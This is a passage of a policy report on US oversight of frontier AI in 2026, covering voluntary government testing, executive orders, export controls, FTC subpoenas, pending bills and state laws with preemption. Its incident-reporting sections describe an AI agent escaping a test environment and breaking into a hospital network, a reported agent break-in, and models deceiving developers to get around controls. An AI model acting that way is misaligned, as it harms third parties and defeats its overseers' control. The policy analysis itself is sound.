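The clause only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for licensing, so they could still require licenses under a statute. This was a small concession, because a president usually needs a statute to impose a duty on a private company anyway.

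The word "mandatory" leaves room for informal requests. If an official phones a company and asks it to wait two weeks, and the company agrees, no one has created a mandatory requirement. Licensing, preclearance and permitting are all forms of permission, so a law that made companies submit their models for testing but let them release those models whatever the result would not clearly count as any of the three. Section 3(c) therefore offers less reassurance about compulsory testing than about compulsory approval.

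A company could not enforce section 3(c) in court, because under section 5 the order creates no legal rights against the government. A developer that believed officials were running a secret licensing system would have to sue under another law, such as the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. A company's lawyers can still use section 3(c) in negotiations, but Trump or a successor could remove it with another order.

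### The government's means of pressure

| Power | What officials can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Stop buying a company's products or label it a security risk | Matters less to a company with few government customers |
| Export rules | Restrict foreign access to a model | Needs a basis in export law |
| Investigations | Demand documents and testimony | Must concern a possible breach of an existing law |
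| Criminal law | Prosecute people or companies | Prosecutors must prove a crime |
| Informal requests | Ask a company to share, delay or limit a model | The company can refuse |

Criminal law could become more important as companies run more AI agents. In section 4 of the order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. Ropes & Gray advised companies to check whether prosecutors could treat their agents' behaviour as unauthorised access. The firm added that such cases are harder to predict because the Supreme Court read the main computer crime law narrowly in 2021.

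### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. This was the harshest known use of the government's buying power against an American AI company. The designation can shut a company out of defence contracts, even as a supplier to other contractors. Anthropic's lawyers argued in court that it came from a social media post by Defense Secretary Hegseth and not from a properly reasoned decision.

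This dispute was about how the armed forces could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic had not refused a test; it had one of the two oldest testing agreements, which CAISI renegotiated that spring. The case shows that officials were willing to treat a refusal on another subject as a security risk, and that cooperating with CAISI did not protect Anthropic. Other companies could reasonably consider both facts when the government asks them for a model, although the case does not show that the government punishes companies for declining tests.

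The Pentagon's defenders can argue that any customer may stop buying a product if it dislikes the supplier's conditions. That is a good reason to end a contract but a weaker one for a risk label, which also affects what other companies can buy.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could be expensive and could change how the company designs its models.

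A company can decline a test but not a subpoena, although it can ask a court to narrow the subpoena. The FTC may therefore obtain records of a break-in that CAISI has no power to demand. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive business practices, and records of a past incident reveal little about what the next model can do.

Both companies had testing agreements, so the subpoenas did not punish them for refusing to sign one. The case matters more for its possible effect on voluntary promises. If a company publicly promised to hire a safety auditor and never did, the FTC might argue that it had deceived its customers, provided the promise mattered to them. The SI Force has been asking companies for such promises. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the FTC, so a request from him is harder to ignore than the same request from CAISI.

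### Models that officials held back

Officials have held back at least three American models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department blocked with export controls. The administration lifted the controls around the beginning of July 2026, ending what *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls a "standoff". The controls were therefore in force after Trump signed section 3(c).

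Export controls can also stop a domestic launch. A company that offers a model over the internet would have to block users abroad, and under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export.

The third was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went only to approved customers for its first 13 days at the government's request.

Anthropic would have risked penalties under export law if it had ignored the controls, whereas OpenAI could apparently have gone ahead with its launch without breaking any rule. But the Commerce Department was restricting a competitor's models at about the same time, so OpenAI had reason to think an order might follow if it refused.

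### Whether this is already an approval system

The Center for American Progress called these arrangements a "de facto licensing system". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) also wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

Officials reviewed GPT-5.6 and OpenAI waited for their agreement before releasing it, which came close to an approval system in practice. Anthropic's two models were under a legal bar. These cases are good evidence that officials could control when some of the most capable models came out.

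These three cases are weaker evidence of a general system, because they all date from the summer of 2026 and involve only two companies. In late June the administration was still emailing Meta to ask for access, which would have been unnecessary if developers had to apply. The evidence would be stronger if officials began routinely holding up releases, or if they imposed export controls on a company a few days after it launched a model without waiting.

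Informal approval is in some ways worse for companies than a licence. A licensing law would normally set criteria and a deadline, and give rejected applicants reasons and a right of appeal. OpenAI had none of these protections when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Informal approval also leaves the public with less information, because officials who only make a request need not record a decision that Congress or a court could examine.

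### Four hard cases

CAISI cannot demand a model from a developer that declines to take part. After the release, its staff could use the public version as customers do, but they would not have a version without safeguards or permission to try jailbreaks. Meta was the last major holdout in June, and the only publicly known consequence for it was a series of emails. Refusing therefore seems to have done Meta little harm, although it might be harder for a company whose chief executive cannot phone the president.

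A developer that releases a model despite a bad result takes more risk. CAISI still could not stop the release, but the Commerce Department might try export controls, and the FTC might investigate if the company had advertised the model as safe. In a lawsuit, the government's warning would help prove that the company knew of the danger. This gives companies a reason to avoid testing, because a developer that skips it receives no warning that it could later be accused of ignoring.

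A model that a company uses only internally is the hardest for the government to reach. Officials can't delay its launch or accuse the company of deceiving customers about it, because it has neither a launch nor customers, and they may not know it exists. The concern is greatest for models that help build their successors. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that responds to their statement, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems carry out AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Tracking this trend would help officials anticipate problems, but it is different from testing a particular company's model.

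Testing before release is most valuable for a model with downloadable weights, because its developer cannot recall the copies. Yet the August framework reportedly excludes these models. A compulsory testing law could apply to an American developer before it published the weights, but not to a Chinese one. If a Chinese company published an equally capable model six months later, the American law would have given defenders six months to fix their software. That delay would help more against cyber attacks than against biological weapons, which take longer to defend against.

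### The argument for voluntary testing

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that companies share more when they choose to cooperate. For example, OpenAI gave British testers prototypes of its safeguards, while a company legally required to provide such access might have had its lawyers negotiate the terms for months. But compulsory access can coexist with informal cooperation, as it does between bank supervisors and banks. A company that chooses what it shares can also withhold the model version that worries it most.

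They also argue that testing is too immature to put into law. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out that researchers still cannot say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours private testers, warned against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place". This is a good reason not to write a pass mark into a statute, but Congress could still make testing compulsory and let officials update the methods. Freedman was endorsing a bill that would make outside assessments compulsory for the largest developers.

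A third reason is competition with China. CAISI estimated in 2026 that two leading Chinese models were six and eight months behind the American frontier, so a 30-day delay would use up between an eighth and a sixth of that lead. The delay need not grow with each release, because a company can develop its next model while officials test the last one. It could grow if the company had to stop using the model for its own research during testing, as the August framework may require. A short review that left internal research alone would therefore reduce the lead by much less than critics suggest, but it would not address the risks of internal use.

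Companies also want to protect their trade secrets. Industry critics said an earlier bill's audits and data-sharing rules could put those secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A voluntary test exposes secrets too, but a company can withdraw if it distrusts the tester. Strict confidentiality rules would partly address this objection, and would matter more as the number of outside testers grew.

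The last reason is that most leading companies already cooperate, so compulsion would add paperwork for little gain. Sacks made a similar point to Trump in May. But companies are most likely to stop cooperating when a test threatens an important launch. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

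### The argument for compulsion

Supporters of compulsory testing point out that a failure can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Opponents can reply that courts already make companies pay for the harm they cause. Liability works for a break-in with a measurable cost, but a company cannot pay in full for a disaster that costs more than it owns, and compensation does not help people who have died.

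Supporters of compulsory testing also argue that companies have a reason to test too little, because a developer bears the full cost of a month's delay but only part of the cost of an accident. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself". However, several companies gave the government access before anyone forced them to, and a serious accident could ruin the developer as well. Companies therefore have good reasons to test, but not necessarily as much as the public would want.

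Compulsory testing also depends on testers finding dangers in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for compulsory assessments, warns that a required assessment before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". With too few staff, CAISI would have to delay releases or approve models without adequate testing.

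Even a well-staffed centre would make mistakes. As an invented example, suppose developers build 40 frontier models a year, two of which are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average it would flag 1.6 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones a year, so about 70% of the flagged models would be safe. In a voluntary system a false alarm might lead to a few meetings and more tests, whereas under a licensing law it could keep a safe model off the market. The test would also miss a dangerous model about once every two and a half years, and official approval might make that model's users less careful.

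Compulsory testing requires some trust that the government will use its power fairly. Someone who thinks the Pentagon treated Anthropic unfairly has good reason to worry about giving officials a veto over the company's models. But the government has already held back models without a testing law. A statute that required evidence, set time limits and allowed appeals could give companies more protection than they have now.

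The case is therefore stronger for compulsory access than for compulsory approval. A law requiring every frontier developer to submit its models for testing would deal with refusals and hidden models, and a mistaken test result would do limited damage. A law requiring permission to release any model would prevent more harm if the tests were accurate, but it would make every testing error more damaging.

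### The bills before Congress

In September 2025, before Mythos, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required developers above a computing threshold to submit their models for government testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Energy Department would have run the programme. Companies that did not comply would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

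Two days after Trump signed Order 14409 in 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that the order was an important step but that many people were asking whether the law could keep up. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that other senators had proposals ranging from a "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence, but that none had a scheduled vote.

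The table compares three bills with a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the leaked draft on 16 October.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who tests | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Training with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties for bigger companies | Private verifiers with a government licence, for the biggest developers | Commerce Secretary, by temporary emergency order |
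| SAFE AI Act, draft | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Development of frontier models | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce asks |

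Obernolte and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act from a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would require every developer above the computing threshold to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The strictest duties would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion.

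Under the FRONTIER Act, the biggest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that an ordinary auditor would check only whether a company had followed its chosen framework, while the verifier would judge whether its safety practices were good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is loose, because a developer that expects enormous benefits could use it to justify a considerable risk.

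A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and for another 90 days after a full written finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

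The July version would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for that purpose, although they might still use them for another stated reason, such as keeping technology from China. The bill would therefore create a power to block models but limit the informal powers the government has now.

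One weakness of the bill is that the regulator could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if smaller models became dangerous. The commentary *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out another: only one line, in the definitions section, creates the office that would have to write most of the rules. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

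The SAFE AI Act goes further. Jacobs, Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) and Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) published an outline of the bill on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

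Government testing might be practical because it would have to cover only about five leading American developers. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that at this scale it could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. The Washington Examiner article argues instead that licensing private verifiers would attract the money and talent needed to develop better tests. But a company would choose and presumably pay its verifier, so licensing would have to prevent verifiers from competing for business by being lenient.

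Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Trump signed it in January 2027, embedded testing might not begin until the summer of 2028.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his news release in Targeted News Service. The bill would create a full licensing system for advanced models. Of the four proposals, it would most affect a company that declined testing, because the company could not lawfully release its model.

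Anthropic's draft would make blocking a model much harder. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

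Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators under this draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape their developer's control. Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with other criticisms. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published an essay with five elements he thinks AI legislation should include.

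The proposals also differ in how they punish violations. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, rising to $10 million for breaking an emergency order, and would make wilful violations of such an order a crime. A developer in the top group has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $9 million a day, so it could probably afford a $1 million daily fine for a while. The SAFE AI Act includes civil penalties and would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Transformer's accounts of the MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft do not mention specific fines.

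### The administration's position on legislation

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a single national standard for AI, according to Ropes & Gray. At that point it mainly wanted to override state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, as officials who had dismissed AI's national security risks began to take them seriously.

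The shift has not led the administration to back compulsory testing. Order 14409 attributes America's lead in AI partly to the refusal to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation. The September accord left open the possibility of writing its four steps into law, but such a law would not by itself give CAISI the right to test a model.

Trump's view matters because Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the new Congress. The SI Force's 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI ends about six weeks after the new Congress convenes.

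## Federal power and state AI laws

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Since 2025 the Trump administration and Republicans in Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. By early December 2026 they had not overridden any of the three laws.

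### What preemption requires

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which places valid federal law above conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find that a statute preempts state law by implication, usually because a company cannot obey both laws or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

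If a federal statute gave developers 15 days to report an accident and a state gave them 72 hours, a developer could obey both by reporting within 72 hours. The state deadline would therefore probably remain enforceable, unless Congress had expressly barred it or a court decided that Congress meant to guarantee developers the full 15 days.

An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, because it instructs federal agencies and is not a statute. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law with rules, but only by using power Congress gave them. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made the same point about Trump's December 2025 order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Butler opposes the administration's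 policy, but the order is consistent with his reading, since Trump wrote in it that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard.

A president can also send government lawyers to argue that a state law violates the Constitution, for example by restricting free speech. If they win, companies no longer have to obey the law, but this is not preemption. The Constitution's guarantees of free speech and equal protection apply to Congress too, so a federal law with the same content could fail for the same reason.

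### The moratorium that the Senate removed

Republicans first tried to block state AI regulation with a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to use. Negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

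The moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new preemption language that November. Congress did not pass that either.

### The December 2025 order

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on a national policy framework for AI. In the text published by the White House, he gave federal agencies six tasks:

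- The Attorney General was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days.
- Commerce was also to deny the states on that list certain leftover money from a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed.
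- Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them while they received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC was to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

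None of these steps cancels a state law. The task force has to win in court, and a state that loses a grant can still keep its law. The FCC proceeding could in theory produce a rule that preempts state laws. But Congress gave the FCC power over communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, and that power probably does not extend to how a developer reports its safety tests.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress. He told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions did not include laws on frontier models, although the advisers could add more exceptions.

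New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Illinois enacted its law the following July.

### The Colorado case

The administration's best-known court challenge is to a different kind of law, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with algorithms used for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. The act required developers and users of these systems to disclose information about them and take steps against discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the federal government asked to join the case on 24 April. According to Axios, it was the first time the Justice Department had intervened in a lawsuit against a state AI law.

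The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It said Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department, 2026). *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) summarises the complaint as a claim that the law both forces developers to discriminate and lets them do so for a favoured purpose.

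This argument was not about preemption, and it has little bearing on frontier models. A court could have accepted all of it without casting doubt on a law that requires developers to publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe.

No court ruled on the argument. Enforcement of the law was on hold when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law mainly requires companies to give people notice. It drops mandatory bias audits and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). EPIC complained that Colorado had removed many safety and testing requirements. The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without winning in court. But Colorado's legislature had already postponed the law in 2025, so the lawsuit may only have sped up a retreat that was under way.

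The FTC was nearly four months late with its part of the order. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Under the reasoning in Trump's order, a state that requires a model to give false answers forces its developer to deceive customers, which federal law forbids. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out how an agency reads the law, and a court can disagree. By late November, neither this theory nor the litigation task force had led to a ruling.

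The laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require a model to change its answers, so the FTC's theory barely applies to them. A free speech challenge would be a greater threat, because these laws make companies publish information. Trump's order directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. But the leading federal bill would also make developers publish safety reports, so a court that accepted a broad version of this argument could strike down the federal replacement too.

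### Proposals in Congress

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The proposals that followed have become steadily less restrictive of state laws.

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people offer and use AI products. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the two are hard to separate, since a law about chatbots might also require changes to how a company trains or tests the underlying model. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good.

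The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the June draft. The resulting FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still apply their general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and protect children. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed this version, according to Capitol Releases.

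The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan suggests that the clause would preempt laws already in force, although the word "new" could be read as protecting them. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at. It gives no end date for the preemption, which the June draft limited to three years.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which lets states set stricter rules than the federal minimum but not more lenient ones. The SAFE AI Act takes the same approach. In her office's announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs called the act "a floor – not a ceiling", and her Republican co-author, Celeste Maloy, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

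| Proposal | State laws it would override | Could a state be stricter? |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years and later five | No |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers in three areas of frontier safety | Not in those areas |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | Laws weaker than the federal one | Yes |
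| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 outline | Laws weaker than the federal one | Yes |

Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is stricter. Suppose a federal law gave companies 15 days to report a wide range of incidents, and New York gave them 72 hours to report a narrower range. New York's law would be stricter about timing but would cover fewer incidents. A court could compare the laws clause by clause and let the shorter deadline stand, or compare them as a whole and reach a different answer.

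None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which makes a federal minimum standard that states could exceed more likely. But Trump's 2025 order called for a federal framework that would "forbid" conflicting state laws, and he can veto a bill without such a ban.

### What the three state laws require

California's legislature passed a tougher frontier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom signed the first of them, SB 53, in September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York Governor Kathy Hochul complained that her state's bill was too vague, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance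 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
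| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same | "Large" frontier developers |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for later violations |
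| Government testing | No | No | No |

The main requirement is that large developers publish a safety framework, a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. These are broadly risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework covers the level of danger at which the company will act, the protection of model weights, and decisions about releasing models or using them internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require as identical.

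Developers also have to publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

California's and New York's laws also cover models that a company uses only internally, which federal testers may not know about. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use, according to the California Legislature. The office does not examine the models itself. New York has a similar requirement and is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services to administer its law, with the power to write and enforce rules.

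Illinois adds the strongest check, a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls SB 315 the first state law to require one. An auditor may find problems that a company would not have disclosed. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, but Illinois does not, so it has less control over who does the audits.

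### Federal testing under state law

No state law requires developers to submit models to CAISI or any other government tester. A company can meet the transparency rule by reporting that no outside evaluator took part.

None of the laws appears to accept a federal test as proof of compliance. The closest provisions concern incident reporting. New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative reporting standard, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's Office of Emergency Services can do the same for federal standards at least as strict as the state's own. No federal reporting law currently exists for them to approve. The SI Force's planned reporting system might eventually qualify, but officials would probably have to publish its requirements first.

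California law could still make federal testing less voluntary, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company committed in its framework to having CAISI test every new frontier model before release, skipping a test could break state law. The company could remove the commitment, but it would have to publish the change within 30 days. Parts of the September accord could also gain legal force if the signers put them in their frameworks. Companies that foresee this may write vaguer frameworks.

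### One incident under three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue is testing an unreleased frontier model. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff discover that an agent has escaped from the test environment and broken into a hospital's network. Equipment has failed and a patient has been hurt, but the staff have shut the agent down and the danger is over.

All three states would probably treat this as a critical safety incident, because the company lost control of a model and someone was injured. If the deadlines run from the moment of discovery, the company has to report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 16 March. If the agent were still interfering with the hospital's equipment, California's deadline would be Tuesday morning.

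The report to California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description, and say whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to Counsel Stack. California's public records law does not cover these reports, so the public may not see it. State officials can share it with the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so CAISI could learn of the escape from California even if the company never contacted it. In Illinois, no auditor would be checking the company's controls yet, because audits do not start until 2028.

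The federal government would want to hear much sooner. The SI Force has warned companies against late notification but has created no legal duty to notify. The publicly known terms of the testing agreements do not require a company to report an incident. Executive Order 14409 would matter only if the company wanted to offer the model for review before releasing it. CAISI could ask to test the model, but the company could refuse.

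An agent might instead break into a software company's server, copy some files and hurt no one, which is closer to what happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. The agent's developer might not have to report that break-in to any of the three states. Their laws generally count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, except when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

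The SI Force would still want a report, so the federal request covers incidents that the state laws miss. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also cover this case, because its summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident without requiring an injury. Replacing the state laws with that bill would strengthen the reporting rules in at least one respect.

### The case for one national rule

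In his order, Trump warns that "50 different regulatory regimes" would make compliance harder, especially for startups. So far, the evidence for this is weak for frontier models. Only three states have laws on them, two of those laws have the same requirements for frameworks, and a startup has no duties under any of them unless it trains a model above the computing threshold. A company can meet the different deadlines by following the shortest one everywhere.

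The number of state laws could grow, though. If ten more states passed laws with their own definitions of an incident, a developer might spend the first hours after a break-in working out which laws applied. States could also start to disagree about what a model should do, and a company cannot easily train a separate model for each state.

Supporters of a national rule can also object that a few states are governing the whole country. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, which would make the laws of California, New York and Illinois close to a national standard. Voters in the other 47 states did not choose the legislators who wrote those laws. Trump makes a related legal argument in his order that some state laws interfere with trade between states. Courts do not always accept this argument. In 2023 the Supreme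 Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

The federal government is also better placed to judge many of the dangers, because some tests require classified information that no state agency holds. This is a good argument for federal testing but a weaker one against state disclosure laws, because a state does not need such information to check whether a company has published its safety plan.

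A federal law could also cover companies that state laws miss. A developer with $300 million in revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years falls below the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York, but it would be a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act, whose definition is based on spending as well as revenue. States would still help enforce the law, since their attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue for penalties.

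### The case for state action

The main argument for state laws is that Congress has not replaced them. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, companies would now face no binding rules written for frontier models, even after the break-ins of summer 2026. General laws on hacking and negligence would still have applied, as opponents of state laws can point out, but those laws mostly operate after someone has been harmed and do not require companies to publish safety plans.

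States have also given Congress a workable model. The June draft closely followed the state laws on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* draws lessons for a federal law from state and foreign rules. Illinois will test yearly audits before Congress decides whether to require them nationally, and Virginia is studying a system of licensed verifiers. If Illinois's audits prove expensive and uninformative, other states can avoid them.

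Support for these laws extends beyond people who usually favour regulation. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concluded in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Companies had already promised much of what the laws require. A state can fine a company that breaks its promise, while the September accord has no comparable penalty.

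Preemption could also leave a gap in regulation if Congress drafted it carelessly. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write several of the rules its duties depend on. If state laws lapsed as soon as Trump signed it, companies could have weaker obligations for months than they have now. If a court later struck down the federal disclosure duties but not the preemption clause, neither the federal duties nor the state laws would apply. Congress could avoid both problems by starting preemption only when the federal duties take effect and ending it if a court strikes them down.

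A state can fine a developer for a false report, but no state law, however it is drafted, can require CAISI to test a model or the NSA to share a classified result.
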